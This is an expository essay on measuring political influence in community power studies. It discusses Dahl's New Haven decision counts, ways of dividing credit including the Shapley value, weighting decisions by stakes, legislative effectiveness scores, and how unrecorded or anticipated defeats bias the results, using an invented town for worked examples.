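Morriss takes an example from the mid-1960s from a book by William Miller. The downtown scheme seemed likely to fail until Mayor Lee persuaded Macy's to put a department store there. One of his administrators seemed anxious throughout the negotiations, and admitted afterwards that it would have been "just awful" without the store. Dahl's rule would credit Lee with a success for the downtown plan, which he clearly did a lot to bring about. Macy's would get no credit, because it neither proposed nor blocked a city policy, although the scheme might have failed if it had refused.

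## Who gets the credit when several people shared in a proposal?

Dahl credited a success to whoever initiated the alternative that finally passed. Usually more than one person has a claim to that. One may think of the proposal, another work out the details and write it down, another put it forward under their own name, and another find the votes or the money. One energetic person may do all of this in a small town, but rarely in a city the size of New Haven. A researcher who credits a proposal there to one person is usually choosing which of these jobs counts as initiating it, whether or not he means to.

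### What "initiated" can mean

Dahl gives the clearest example of the problem, a company president who announces policies that the head of sales had already proposed to him. The president gets every success if initiating means sponsoring a policy, but the head of sales gets them all if it means having the idea. Dahl thought that dates could reveal a good deal in such cases. He thought a full record of when each Soviet leader had revealed his position on various issues would help to show who was running the country, and that a similar record would clear up some of the mystery around White House aides such as Harry Hopkins under Franklin Roosevelt and Sherman Adams under Dwight Eisenhower.

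But coming first is only a necessary condition for power, so it doesn't settle who ran the company. Dahl wrote that every policy the president announced had come from the head of sales, but not that the president announced every policy the head of sales suggested. Suppose the head of sales sends up fifty ideas a year and the president adopts five. If he sent up only those five and the president adopted them all, the list of announced policies would be the same. But in the first case the president is choosing, and in the second he may just be announcing whatever he is given.

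Dahl's measure of power distinguishes the two cases. He defined A's power over B as $M = p_1 - p_2$, where $p_1$ is the probability that B does something if A acts, and $p_2$ is the probability that B does it if A doesn't. Assume the president would never have thought of these policies himself, so that $p_2 = 0$. Then the head of sales has $M = 5/50 = 0.1$ in the first company and $M = 5/5 = 1$ in the second. But to calculate this, a researcher has to know about the forty-five suggestions that failed, which nobody announces.

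Sidney Silverman's bill to abolish hanging has a known sponsor but raises a different difficulty. According to a note in *Power in New Haven*, Silverman was an energetic member of parliament but could not get the bill through without the government's support. The government controls most of the timetable in the House of Commons, so an ordinary member's bill can run out of time even if most members favour it. If initiating means sponsoring, Silverman alone gets the success, but if it means securing passage, the government gets it for rearranging the order of business.

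Asking whether Silverman could have passed the bill on his own is a harsh test, since a prime minister can't pass a bill alone either. It is fairer to compare what would have happened without him and without the government. The bill was heading for failure without the government's help, but if Silverman hadn't sponsored it, another member might have sponsored a similar bill, or ministers might have introduced their own. So Silverman may have been easier to replace than the government, even if he did most of the work.

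In New Haven, the jobs involved in making a proposal were divided almost completely among different people when the city created its Redevelopment Agency in 1950, a year after Congress passed a housing act with a programme for urban renewal. Lee, who was not yet mayor in 1950, told Dahl that the "father" of redevelopment in the city was Henry Wells, a political scientist who had come to him that year and explained the federal act. By Lee's account, Wells and an alderman named Norton Levine drafted the local law, Lee recommended some safeguards, and they wrote it in Lee's office at the Yale News Bureau.

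Domhoff accepts that Wells pressed the city to act, but found that Wells got his information from Norris Andrews, a city planner. He also found minutes showing that by July 1950 the Chamber of Commerce knew enough to write to the mayor, urging him to set up an independent redevelopment agency. The Chamber also wrote to the aldermen, and pointed out in its August newsletter that they had created such an agency shortly afterwards.

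| Meaning of "initiated" | Who gets the success for the 1950 agency |
|---|---|
| Having the idea | Wells, by Lee's account; or Andrews, who informed Wells; or the Chamber, by its own account |
| Drafting | Wells and Levine, with something for Lee |
| Sponsoring | Whoever put the law before the aldermen, which Lee didn't mention |
| Securing passage | The Democratic majority among the aldermen, or the Chamber if its letters changed any votes |

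The Chamber's letters came before the vote. But Domhoff reports that Dahl thought the Democrats created the agency largely to take the initiative away from a Republican mayor, and a majority with that motive would probably have voted for it without any letters. Domhoff himself thinks it is futile to trace the initiative to one person, because so many businessmen and planners had been waiting for the federal act. He seems to be right about this agency, and that is a problem for Dahl's procedure, which has to credit the success to somebody.

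### Where the record starts

Who counts as the initiator can also depend on the date from which a researcher starts reading the records. Domhoff's main charge against the New Haven study is that downtown business and Yale backed redevelopment before Lee took office. The City Plan Commission, chaired by a telephone executive, hired planners in 1941, and by 1943 they had marked the Oak Street slums for institutional use. Yale officials met the Redevelopment Agency in October 1951. Lee, however, told Dahl that redevelopment began in February 1955. According to Domhoff, Dahl argued in *Who Governs?* that the earlier planning had led nowhere because it was expensive, the city had no political process for agreeing on a plan, and officials saw more to lose than to gain by pushing it. So the two men disagree partly about the facts and partly about what counts as starting something. A researcher who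 starts in 1941 would credit the planners and the businessmen who supported them with initiating the clearance of Oak Street, while one who starts in 1955 would credit Lee and his staff, although Domhoff says the plan had basically not changed.

Starting the record even earlier might give some of the credit back to Lee. He became an alderman in 1939 and, with others on the board, pressed for a City Plan Commission, which later hired the planners. His success would then be for something quite different from what he did as mayor.

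In the invented town, the council minutes list the Mayor and the Planner as joint proposers of the downtown plan, and the Mayor alone as proposer of the parking garage and the street fair. Suppose the Planner's old memos show that all three were the Planner's ideas. If the first source gets the credit, the Planner has four of the six successes, or 67%. The Mayor's share falls from 57%, based on the minutes alone, to 17%, for the veto of the playground. The Merchant also has 17%.

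Suppose an even older letter turns up, in which the Merchant complained to the Planner about parking. If the garage was therefore the Merchant's idea, the Planner has 50%, the Merchant 33% and the Mayor 17%, so one letter has moved the Merchant ahead of the Mayor.

Dahl's 1957 article offers some help in deciding when to stop tracing a proposal back. A must act before B and have some connection with B, which rules out people whose ideas never reached anyone involved. B must also have acted differently because of A. By that standard, the Merchant's letter matters only if the Planner would not otherwise have thought of a garage, and the Planner probably would have if half the town was complaining about parking.

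A researcher who can't apply this test to every decision might prefer a fixed starting point, such as the first document in the city's files, which at least treats all the decisions alike. But city files usually begin when an official writes something down, so this choice favours officials over the people who talked to them. That is a serious bias in a study of whether businessmen privately influenced officials.

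### Rules for dividing one success

After deciding who contributed, the researcher still has to divide the credit. Giving each contributor a full success, as in the first scoring of the invented town, measures how much of what succeeded each person had a hand in. But the total then grows with the number of names, so a mayor who likes large committees would shrink the shares of everyone outside them. If ten people had proposed the downtown plan together instead of two, the successes would have added up to fifteen instead of seven, and the Merchant's share would have dropped from 14% to 7%.

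With equal shares, the Mayor and the Planner each get half a success for the downtown plan. The Mayor then has 3.5 successes out of six (58%), the Planner 1.5 (25%) and the Merchant 1 (17%). Each proposal counts once however many people signed it, so the Merchant would keep 17% even if ten people had signed the plan. Equal shares are a reasonable convention when nobody knows who did what, but they don't measure how much each person contributed. A planner who spent a year on the plan would get the same half as one who checked the width of the streets.

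A researcher can also credit only the sponsor. If the Mayor put the downtown plan to the council, the Mayor has 67% and the Planner and the Merchant have 17% each. The Mayor and the Planner have swapped the shares they had when the first source got the credit. Sponsorship is easy to check, and voters can use it to decide whom to hold responsible. But it is a poor measure of influence behind the scenes, which Dahl used interviews to study.

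Another option is to treat the people who shared the work as one participant. Dahl allowed this in 1957, writing that the actors in a power relation could be groups, offices or governments as well as individuals. If the Mayor and the Planner count together as "city hall", there is no credit to divide, and city hall has five of the six successes, or 83%. This suits someone who wants to know whether officials or businessmen led, but it can't show whether the Mayor was directing the Planner or the other way round.

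### The Shapley value

All these rules ignore whether a plan could have gone ahead without a given person. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, is based on exactly that. Imagine that the participants join a project one at a time, in some order. At some point the group becomes able to carry the project through, and the person whose arrival made the difference gets all the credit for that order. Then repeat this for every possible order and take each person's average. For $n$ participants, person $i$ gets

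$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\bigl[v(S_i^R \cup \{i\}) - v(S_i^R)\bigr]$$

where $R$ runs over all $n!$ orders, $S_i^R$ is the set of people who joined before $i$ in order $R$, and $v$ is 1 for a group that can carry the project through and 0 for one that can't.

Suppose a plan needs the Mayor and either of two experts, A and B. There are six orders:

| Order of joining | Whose arrival is enough |
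|---|---|
| Mayor, A, B | A |
| Mayor, B, A | B |
| A, Mayor, B | Mayor |
| B, Mayor, A | Mayor |
| A, B, Mayor | Mayor |
| B, A, Mayor | Mayor |

The Mayor gets two-thirds of the credit and each expert gets one-sixth. The Mayor gets more because the experts can replace each other, but no one can replace the Mayor. With only one expert, the Mayor and the expert would each get half. With $k$ interchangeable experts, the Mayor gets $k/(k+1)$ and the experts split the rest equally.

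Under the Shapley value, the shares for one decision add up to one success, people in identical positions get identical shares, a person who never makes a difference gets nothing, and shares from separate decisions can be added together. Shapley proved that no other rule has all four properties. Dahl mentioned game theory in 1957 as another approach to power and cited an article on power in committees by Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik, but he did not use game theory in his New Haven count.

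The Shapley value measures how hard people were to replace, so its results can look strange if one thinks of credit as a reward for work. Expert B gets a sixth of the credit even if the Mayor only ever called expert A. If ten members of parliament would have been willing to sponsor the hanging bill, and only the government could find time for it, the government gets 10/11 of the credit, or 91%, and Silverman gets less than 1%, the same as nine colleagues who did nothing. In the invented town, if a second planner could have drawn up the downtown plan just as well, the Mayor has 61% of all the credit, the Planner 19%, the Merchant 17%, and the second planner 3% for having been available.

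To divide the credit this way, the researcher also has to know which groups could have succeeded, including groups that never formed. This is hard to establish, as New Haven's Oak Street project shows. The city couldn't apply for federal money until it had a private buyer for the cleared land, and Yale agreed to bid. According to a transcript that Domhoff quotes, the university's president, Whitney Griswold, told Dahl that Lee and his redevelopment administrator had said in public "again and again" that the project would have died without Yale. If so, the city and Yale were both indispensable, and each gets half of the credit for Oak Street.

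But when the city auctioned the land in 1957, Yale lost. It would not go above $1,150,000, and Domhoff says the eventual winner was prepared to pay only $100,000 more. So perhaps the city needed either Yale or another developer, in which case the city gets two-thirds of the credit and Yale one-sixth. Yale did the same things in both versions. Which version is right depends on whether the other developers would have come forward early enough to satisfy Washington, and this was never tested because Yale had already agreed to bid.

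The shares also depend on whom the researcher counts as a participant. Oak Street needed the state highway commissioner to pay for a connecting road and Connecticut's highest court to uphold the redevelopment law. If the city, Yale, the commissioner and the court were all indispensable, each gets a quarter of the credit. It would be odd to say that the judges were responsible for a quarter of Oak Street, or that they had as much influence on it as Lee did.

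| Rule | Mayor | Planner | Merchant | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit to each | 57% | 29% | 14% | Who had a hand in what succeeded? |
| Equal shares | 58% | 25% | 17% | How do six decisions divide up, if joint proposers count equally? |
| Sponsor only | 67% | 17% | 17% | Who took public responsibility? |
| First source, with P1 to P3 traced to the Planner | 17% | 67% | 17% | Whose ideas did the town adopt? |
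| Shapley value, with a second planner available | 61% | 19% | 17% | Who was hard to do without? |

The Shapley value suits the question of who governs because it comes closest to Dahl's idea that power makes a difference to what happens, but researchers rarely know enough to calculate it. When they don't, equal shares are probably the best choice for the main ranking, with a second ranking by sponsor or by first source beside it. If the Mayor leads both rankings, the choice of rule doesn't matter much. If the Mayor leads one and the Planner the other, as in the table, the researcher should report that before concluding that either of them runs the town.

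### When one backer would have been enough

Some outcomes are overdetermined, meaning that more people or causes pushed for them than were needed. Suppose the Mayor and the Planner could each have got the downtown plan through the council alone, and both backed it. The plan would still have passed if either one had stayed out, so neither one's support made a difference, and Dahl's $M$ is zero for both. Yet the plan would not have passed if both had stayed out.

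*Power and Luck* (2012) quotes the political theorist Brian Barry's definition of luck as "the probability of getting what you want without trying". In his terms, decisiveness is how much trying increases that probability. The Mayor was certain to get the downtown plan without trying, because the Planner would have seen to it, so on these definitions the Mayor was lucky and not decisive. The same reasoning applies to the Planner. It is hard to accept this about both of them at once, since each was lucky because of the other's effort.

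The credit rules don't help in this case. Full credit gives the Mayor and the Planner one success each, and crediting the sponsor gives the whole success to whoever's name was on the plan. Equal shares and the Shapley value both give them half each, but they would do the same if the plan had needed both people. In that case either person could have killed the plan by refusing to help, whereas here neither could.

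Vetoes are probably overdetermined more often than initiations, because a proposal that needs several people's consent fails as soon as one of them refuses. If the town's bank had also been ready to stop the business tax, neither its opposition nor the Merchant's made a difference, because the other's was enough. The researcher could credit whichever of them spoke first, but the Merchant might then lose his only success because the bank objected sooner.

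Describing the outcome more narrowly sometimes helps. If Wells had never visited Lee in 1950, New Haven would probably still have got a redevelopment agency, since the Chamber and the city's planners wanted one too. But the agency might have come some months later, or without the safeguards Lee recommended. The Chamber asked for an agency that was independent and would consider commercial and industrial questions as well as housing, so its letters may have affected what kind of agency the aldermen created, even if they didn't affect whether there was one. But narrower descriptions, like dividing up the downtown plan, credit everyone involved with extra successes.

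When even that doesn't work, the researcher can mark the decision as overdetermined and recalculate the ranking without it. In the invented town, leaving out the downtown plan gives the Mayor 60% and the Planner and the Merchant 20% each. The Mayor still leads, but the Planner is no longer ahead of the Merchant.

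## Should every decision count the same?

However a researcher divides the credit, a plain count gives every decision the same weight. In the invented town, the Mayor's success in holding a one-afternoon street fair counts as much as the Merchant's success in stopping a tax that every business would have paid each year. A mayor could therefore raise their share by holding a fair every month.

Fixing this by giving the tax more weight would require a scale, and Dahl had argued in 1957 that no general one exists. He could almost always get each of ten students to come to an examination on a Friday afternoon when they would rather have left for New York or Northampton. The New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from staying past the legal limit. Dahl thought nobody could say whether he or the police had more power without first deciding to treat the two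 relationships as comparable. The kind of response, the number of people and the change in probability all differed, and he saw no valid way to combine them. Counting people would not solve the problem either, since getting 49 undergraduates to support federal aid to education is not equivalent to getting 49 senators to support it.

Dahl did describe two extreme ways to compare scopes. Under the strict one, A's scope is greater than B's only if it contains everything in B's and at least one thing more. By that standard the Mayor doesn't outrank the Planner, who proposed the bus route alone, or the Merchant, who stopped the tax. All three outrank the Parents, who have no successes, but they can't be ranked against each other. Under the loose one, the researcher treats a broad category of responses as comparable and counts them. Dahl's New Haven count does this within each issue-area.

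He left the choice between such definitions to the researcher. One study might treat all the Senate's roll-call votes as comparable, another only the votes on foreign policy, and a third only the foreign policy votes that involved large sums. Giving decisions equal weight is also such a choice. Someone who counts the fair and the tax as one each assumes that they are alike for the purpose at hand, and should be able to say why. Because Dahl kept three separate lists, he never had to say how many school decisions equalled one nomination, but he still had to treat the decisions within each list as equals.

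### Weighing decisions by what is at stake

Polsby offered some guidance in *Community Power and Political Theory* (1963). He listed four things that make a decision important: how many people its outcome affects, how many kinds of resources it distributes, how much of them it distributes, and how drastically it changes the existing distribution. He meant these as criteria for choosing issues to study. That is already a crude form of weighting, because every issue the researcher leaves out gets a weight of zero. (The criteria don't help with important issues that never came up for decision, which are a separate problem.)

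The political scientist Raymond Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, noted that neither Polsby nor Andrew McFarland, who suggested four more criteria in 1969, said where to draw the line between important and unimportant issues. Some issues are well above any reasonable line, and Dahl hardly needed one to justify studying redevelopment in New Haven. In 1966 the city's renewal programme measured $790 per resident, compared with an average of $54 for all cities. But drawing a line wouldn't settle how much more one redevelopment decision should count than another.

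To see what happens when the criteria become weights, suppose the six proposals in the invented town had these stakes:

| | People affected | Money, first year | Money, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 Downtown plan | 3,000 | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| P2 Parking garage | 1,500 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| P3 Street fair | 8,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| P4 Business tax | 200 | $1,000,000 | $10,000,000 |
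| P5 Playground | 600 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| P6 Bus route | 1,000 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |

If each decision counts in proportion to the people it affects, the Merchant has 1% of the weighted successes and the Mayor has 76%, mostly because of the fair. If each counts in proportion to the money involved, the Merchant has 18% over the first year and 64% over ten years, because the tax would have recurred every year while the town pays for the downtown plan once. Polsby's list includes both people and amounts, but it has no rule for weighing one against the other or for choosing how many years to count.

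The figures also depend on how the researcher interprets "affected". The table counts the 200 business owners who would have paid the tax. It leaves out their customers, who might have paid higher prices, and everyone who would have used what the tax funded. If the money was for schools, the tax would have affected most of the town.

The fourth criterion is hard to apply to vetoes. The vetoed tax distributed nothing and changed nothing, so a researcher who judged importance by what actually happened would give it, and every other successful veto, a weight of zero. The fair comparison is between the town with the tax and the town without it. That requires estimating the effects of a tax the town never collected, which is harder than looking up the cost of a garage.

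### The weights used for members of Congress

Political scientists who study legislatures already have a weighted count in regular use. Craig Volden of the University of Virginia and Alan Wiseman of Vanderbilt University direct the Center for Effective Lawmaking, which publishes a Legislative Effectiveness Score for every member of the US Congress. It measures how well members move the bills they sponsor towards becoming law. According to the Center for Effective Lawmaking's *Methodology*, a bill can reach five stages: introduction, action in committee, action beyond committee, passage by its own chamber, and enactment. For legislator $i$ in a chamber of $N$ members, the score is

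$$\text{LES}_i = \frac{N}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\frac{c_{ik} + 5\,s_{ik} + 10\,g_{ik}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(c_{jk} + 5\,s_{jk} + 10\,g_{jk}\right)}$$

where $k$ is the stage, $c$ is the number of the legislator's commemorative bills that reached it, $s$ the number of substantive ones, and $g$ the number that were both substantive and significant. Each of the five fractions is a success share of the kind Dahl used, with weights of 1, 5 and 10. Multiplying by $N/5$ makes the average score in each chamber equal to 1.

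The formula also weights the stages, although it assigns no explicit weight to any of them. The UVA Batten School's *Scoring Effectiveness in Congress* quotes Wiseman as saying that in some Congresses as few as 3 to 4% of public bills become law. If 4% do, and the mix of bills is the same at every stage, the denominator for enactment is one twenty-fifth of the denominator for introduction, so getting a bill enacted adds 25 times as much to the score as introducing it.

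Wiseman explained the weights by saying that not all bills are equally challenging, and compared renaming a post office with reforming health care. Difficulty and importance often go together, but a sponsor may have to fight for years over the name of a post office, while Congress may pass a large appropriation with little argument. Importance is the better basis for weights when the question is who governs.

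In practice, a bill's significance depends on press coverage. For Congresses up to early 2015, a bill was significant if the *Congressional Quarterly Almanac* wrote it up at the end of the year. Later bills needed at least two mentions in the same publisher's magazine, and since the 117th Congress (2021–2023) bills have also qualified if they were listed as a key vote or discussed in certain fact sheets. Bills for renamings, commemorations and private relief for individuals are commemorative, and all remaining bills are substantive. With these rules, researchers don't have to judge importance case by case, but reporters may cover a bill because it is controversial or its sponsor is famous.

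The three classes also differ greatly in size. *Legislative Effectiveness in the United States Senate* (Volden and Wiseman, 2018) reports that senators introduced 69,398 bills between 1973 and 2015, of which 4,989 were commemorative and 4,596 were significant. The other 86% are in the middle class and all have a weight of 5. A small change to a reporting deadline can therefore get the same weight as the reorganisation of an agency if neither got much coverage.

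If we apply these weights to the invented town, the fair weighs 1, the garage, the playground and the bus route weigh 5 each, and the downtown plan and the tax weigh 10 each. The Mayor then has 46% of the weighted successes, the Planner 33% and the Merchant 22%. The Merchant gains but doesn't catch up, because the Mayor's plan also weighs 10.

Volden and Wiseman report on each Congress after it ends. Vanderbilt University's *Legislative gridlock did not stop lawmaking* (2025) announced their findings for the 118th Congress (2023–2025). They also rate a member above expectations if the member's score is more than one and a half times a benchmark based on seniority, majority status and committee positions. Mackenzie Dobson, a political scientist at the University of Tennessee, told Matt Grossmann (2026), in *Can we make legislators more effective?*, that similar scores now exist for all the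 state houses. She and her colleagues used them to test training programmes for new legislators, and found no measurable improvement among those who attended.

She also warned that a legislator who scores 2.5 in Tennessee isn't necessarily more effective than one who scores 1 in Michigan, because each score is relative to the other members of the same chamber. The formula therefore doesn't solve Dahl's problem of comparability.

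### What the score leaves out

Volden and Wiseman count only the progress of a member's own bills, so they say contrarian senators such as Tom Coburn and Paul Wellstone score poorly "despite their otherwise great influence". The Center for Effective Lawmaking's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that a low score need not mean someone is an ineffective lawmaker, because the score leaves out blocking opponents' proposals and working behind the scenes on other people's bills. This kind of count gives the Merchant in the invented town a score of zero, whatever the weights. Dahl's unweighted count includes vetoes, so it is better suited to finding someone like him.

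In 2016 the political scientist Lazarus compared Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders as lawmakers by counting the bills and amendments each had passed per year. Daniel Schuman objected in First Branch Forecast's *Washington Post’s Monkey Cage Blog Published an Article Measuring Legislative Effectiveness* (2016) that some measures matter more than others, that one bill can contain many ideas, and that the count left out what the two had blocked, the bargains they had struck and their oversight of the government. He concluded that there is no good quantitative way to measure legislative effectiveness. Schuman was criticizing an unweighted count. Weighting measures by importance would answer his first objection, at least roughly, but would not account for the bills the two had blocked.

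There is some evidence that a more elaborate score is better than a simple success rate. Bucchianeri, Volden and Wiseman (2023), in *Supplemental Appendix for Legislative Effectiveness in the American States*, compared several measures with survey-based rankings of North Carolina's legislators. Their own score explained 46% of the variation in the rankings, while "hit rates", based on how many of a sponsor's bills succeeded, explained 25–43%. The gap narrowed when they controlled for factors such as party and seniority, with 66% explained using their score and 57–62% using hit rates.

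This comparison doesn't test the weights of 1, 5 and 10 separately, because the score also differs from a hit rate by counting stages and rewarding people who sponsor more bills. Surveys of who is effective also resemble the reputational method that Dahl criticised Hunter for using. If reputations are the standard, a weighted count can at best reproduce them. The main article, Bucchianeri, Volden and Wiseman's *Legislative Effectiveness in the American States* (2025), acknowledges that the surveys may measure something slightly different, since party leaders who act behind the scenes can have more power than their own bills suggest.

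### One decision or three

Before weighting decisions, a researcher has to decide where one ends and the next begins. Suppose the Mayor's parking garage involved choosing a site, borrowing the money and setting the charges. Counting these as three decisions gives the Mayor six successes out of nine instead of four out of seven, which raises the Mayor's share from 57% to 67%. Giving the garage a weight of 3 would have the same effect, but readers are less likely to notice the choice of how to divide decisions than an explicit weight.

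Combining decisions has the opposite effect. If the researcher treats the downtown plan, the garage and the bus route as a single rebuilding programme that the Mayor and the Planner proposed together, the Mayor has three successes and the Merchant has one. The Planner falls from two successes to one, which ties him with the Merchant, though nobody in the town has done anything differently.

Members of Congress often get their proposals enacted as parts of other people's bills. In *More Effective Than We Thought*, Casas Salleras, Denny and Wilkerson counted these "hitchhikers" as successes for their sponsors and found a more productive, less hierarchical and less partisan lawmaking process. The usual method counts only bills that pass under their sponsor's own name, so it had missed part of what less prominent members achieved.

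Since the 117th Congress, Volden and Wiseman have also given sponsors credit when language from their bills becomes law in other bills. Their software compares the five-word sequences in a bill with those in enacted laws, and if enough of them match, the sponsor gets credit as though the bill itself had gone beyond committee, passed its chamber and become law. The Center for Effective Lawmaking has compared the old and new scores for two Congresses, and reports correlations of 0.89 and 0.90 in the House and 0.97 and 0.98 in the Senate. The House correlations are high, but they leave about a fifth of the variation in one version unexplained by the other, which is enough to move individual members a long way. They are also compatible with the finding about partisanship, since many members of the minority party could gain a little without changing the overall order much.

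One solution is to fix the weight of the whole decision before dividing it. If the garage weighs 1, each of its three parts weighs a third, and splitting it no longer helps the Mayor. The researcher can then credit the parts to different people. If the Merchant set the charges, the Merchant gets a third of a success. The Merchant's share then rises from 14% to 19%, and the Mayor's falls to 52%. This would also record partial wins that the plain count misses, such as getting the planners to move a road. But the researcher still has to decide what counts as the whole decision and whether its parts matter equally.

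### Four successes out of five

The Mayor's success rate in the invented town is 80% and the Planner's is 100%, but the Mayor made only five attempts and the Planner two. If each attempt were a random draw with a fixed chance of success, the 95% confidence interval for the Mayor's chance would be roughly 28% to 99%. If his true chance were 28%, he would win at least four out of five about one time in forty, and if it were just over 99%, he would lose at least one about as rarely. The interval would be roughly 16% to 100% for the Planner's two successes and 2.5% to 100% for the Merchant's single veto.

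These ranges overlap too much to support a ranking. Even if the Mayor and the Planner were equally likely to succeed, the one defeat in their seven attempts would be the Mayor's five times out of seven by chance, because he made five of the attempts.

More cases narrow the interval, but slowly. A later study of Lawrence, Kansas, followed 29 issues, and someone who won 23 of 29 would have an interval of about 60% to 92%. Small numbers can also produce extremely large scores. The Center for Effective Lawmaking calculates a separate score for each issue area, again with an average of 1. Occasionally a member scores more than 100, usually in an area with very few bills.

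Unequal weights make a small sample effectively smaller. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of cases is $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$. Six equally weighted decisions count as six, but if the tax weighs 10 and the other five weigh 1 each, the effective number is $15^2/105$, or about 2.1. The weighted ranking is then based on about as much evidence as two equally weighted decisions.

The intervals assume a random sample, which reconstructed decisions are not. Dahl didn't draw his eight education decisions at random from everything the schools had decided. Researchers choose decisions because they seem important or because the people involved will talk about them, and adding more cases chosen the same way wouldn't remove that bias. The intervals also assume that attempts are independent and have a fixed chance of success. But a mayor picks which proposals to bring forward and may drop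 the ones he expects to lose. His victory on the downtown plan might also have made the council readier to back him on the playground.

If, on the other hand, the six proposals were everything the town decided that year, the Mayor's 80% success rate and the Planner's 100% have no sampling error. The uncertainty returns if someone claims that the Planner was more likely to win, or would do better next year. So the intervals are useful mainly as a warning that if even a random sample of this size couldn't separate the Mayor from the Planner, a hand-picked one doesn't justify more confidence.

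Leaving out each decision in turn and recalculating the shares tests the ranking without assuming random sampling. In the plain count, the Mayor comes first every time, with a share that ranges from 50% to 67%. The Planner's second place is less secure, because the Planner ties with the Merchant if either the downtown plan or the bus route is left out.

### Reporting several weightings

A researcher who has tried several sets of weights should publish them all together, including the ones that give inconvenient results. For the invented town, the table would look like this:

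| Weighting | Mayor | Planner | Merchant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every decision counts once | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| Garage coded as three decisions | 67% | 22% | 11% |
| 1, 5 or 10 by significance | 46% | 33% | 22% |
| People affected | 76% | 23% | 1% |
| Money, first year | 45% | 37% | 18% |
| Money, ten years | 17% | 19% | 64% |
| Tax weighs 10, everything else 1 | 25% | 12.5% | 62.5% |

The Mayor leads in five of the seven rows, but that count depends on which rows are included. He loses only in the two rows where the tax outweighs everything he won put together. If every other decision has a weight of 1, the Merchant passes the Planner once the tax weighs more than 2, and passes the Mayor once it weighs more than 4.

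Reporting that threshold is often better than defending a particular weight. Readers may disagree about whether the tax should count as six decisions or twelve, but they can judge whether it mattered more than the downtown plan, the garage, the fair and the playground combined. If they think it clearly did, the Merchant was the most influential person in town that year, and if they think it clearly didn't, the Mayor was. If it is close, the researcher would do better to find out more about the tax than to reconstruct another minor decision like the fair.

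In the larger town, the mayor initiates thirty unopposed proposals and the leading businessmen veto three. By the same calculation, the businessmen overtake the mayor only if each veto weighs more than ten of the mayor's proposals. That is a high threshold, but they could meet it if the thirty were mostly permits and fairs. Dahl thought that New Haven's downtown businessmen could often stop proposals that directly hurt them, so the weight given to the proposals they stopped matters for his conclusion too.

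It is best to choose the weights before adding up the successes. Otherwise, someone who already believes that businessmen run the town will favor the ten-year column because it supports that belief. The ledger should also be public, with one line for each decision showing who got the credit and what was at stake. Readers who disagree with the weights could then apply their own, which readers of *Who Governs?* could not do.

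## What happens to defeats that were never recorded?

Even a public ledger with agreed weights contains only proposals that left some trace. In the invented town, the Mayor proposed one business tax and the Merchant stopped it. Suppose the Mayor had also drafted taxes on hotel rooms and delivery vans, but kept both drafts to himself because he expected the Merchant to fight them too. A researcher reconstructing the year's decisions would probably find neither, because nobody proposed or rejected them.

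If the drafts came to light, the researcher could enter each one as a defeat for the Mayor and a veto for the Merchant:

| | Share, as recorded | Share, with the two taxes | Rate, as recorded | Rate, with the two taxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor | 57% | 44% | 80% | 57% |
| Planner | 29% | 22% | 100% | 100% |
| Merchant | 14% | 33% | 100% | 100% |

The Merchant now has three vetoes instead of one and has overtaken the Planner, although he did nothing about either tax and may not have known about them. In the 1930s, the political scientist Carl Friedrich called this kind of caution the "rule of anticipated reactions", meaning that people hold back or change what they do because of how they expect someone else to respond.

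### Which way the gaps push the scores

Anticipated reactions are one of several reasons why an entry may be missing or wrong, and these don't all favor the same person.

| What happened | What the ledger shows | Effect on the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dropped a proposal, expecting opposition | Nothing | The proposer's rate is too high and the feared person's share is too low |
| Someone kept another person's proposal off the agenda | Nothing | The share of whoever controls the agenda is too low |
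| Someone softened a proposal before making it | A full success for the proposer | The proposer's share is too high and the feared person's is too low |
| Someone tried and failed, and informants forgot or hid it | Nothing | That person's rate is too high, and so is everyone's share except the blocker's, if there was one |

Suppose the Mayor decides what the council discusses, and he never listed the Parents' requests for a crossing guard and a library. If those two refusals are recorded as successes for him, but the two taxes he was afraid to propose are left out, he succeeds in six of nine cases, or 67%. If the taxes are recorded too, he succeeds in six of eleven, or 55%, almost the same as in the original ledger. A researcher who looks only for the taxes will therefore rate the Mayor's influence lower than one who also looks for the refused requests.

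Unrecorded defeats mostly affect the success rate. If the Planner once suggested a market hall and a cycle path and the council showed no interest in either, his rate should be 50% instead of 100%. His share stays the same, because nobody in particular blocked him.

Businessmen can also rank too high when their defeats go unrecorded. Wolfinger cites Delbert Miller, who identified a "power structure" of big businessmen in Seattle by asking about reputations. The most important issue during Miller's research was a proposed right-to-work law, which would have stopped unions from making membership a condition of employment. Most of the leaders he had identified favoured the law but were afraid to say so in public, and it failed. A count of public proposals would not include this as a defeat for them.

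### Threats that work leave no veto

It is harder to notice that a proposal was softened than that one is missing, because the softened proposal still appears in the record. The standard model for such cases is a bargaining model that Romer and Rosenthal published in 1978, in which one side makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and the other accepts it or keeps things as they are.

The Mayor's business tax would have cost its 200 payers an average of $5,000 a year each. Suppose that every payer would pay the same amount, and that the Merchant's ideal tax is $1,000, because it would repair the streets his customers use. If he dislikes a tax that is too high as much as one that is too low by the same amount, he is indifferent between no tax and a tax of $2,000. In general, if the present level is $q$ and his ideal is a higher level $m$, the highest level he will accept is

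$$2m - q = 2 \times 1{,}000 - 0 = 2{,}000.$$

A Mayor who knows this proposes $2,000, and the tax passes without opposition. The Merchant's veto power has saved each business $3,000 a year, but the ledger records only a fifth success for the Mayor. The shares are now 71% for the Mayor, 29% for the Planner and zero for the Merchant. The Merchant had 14% in the original ledger because the Mayor proposed too high a tax, which gave him something to block. A well-informed Mayor never does that, so the Merchant never gets a success.

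The same logic applies to American presidents, whose vetoes are publicly recorded. Charles Cameron's *The Presidential Veto* distinguishes the power to veto from actual vetoes. Vetoes happen when Congress misjudges what the president will accept, or when both sides gamble on whether Congress can override him. Presidents vetoed 434 bills between 1945 and 1992, only about 2% of what Congress passed, although the rate reached 20% for very important bills when the president's opponents controlled Congress. The power to veto may have changed many of the other 98%.

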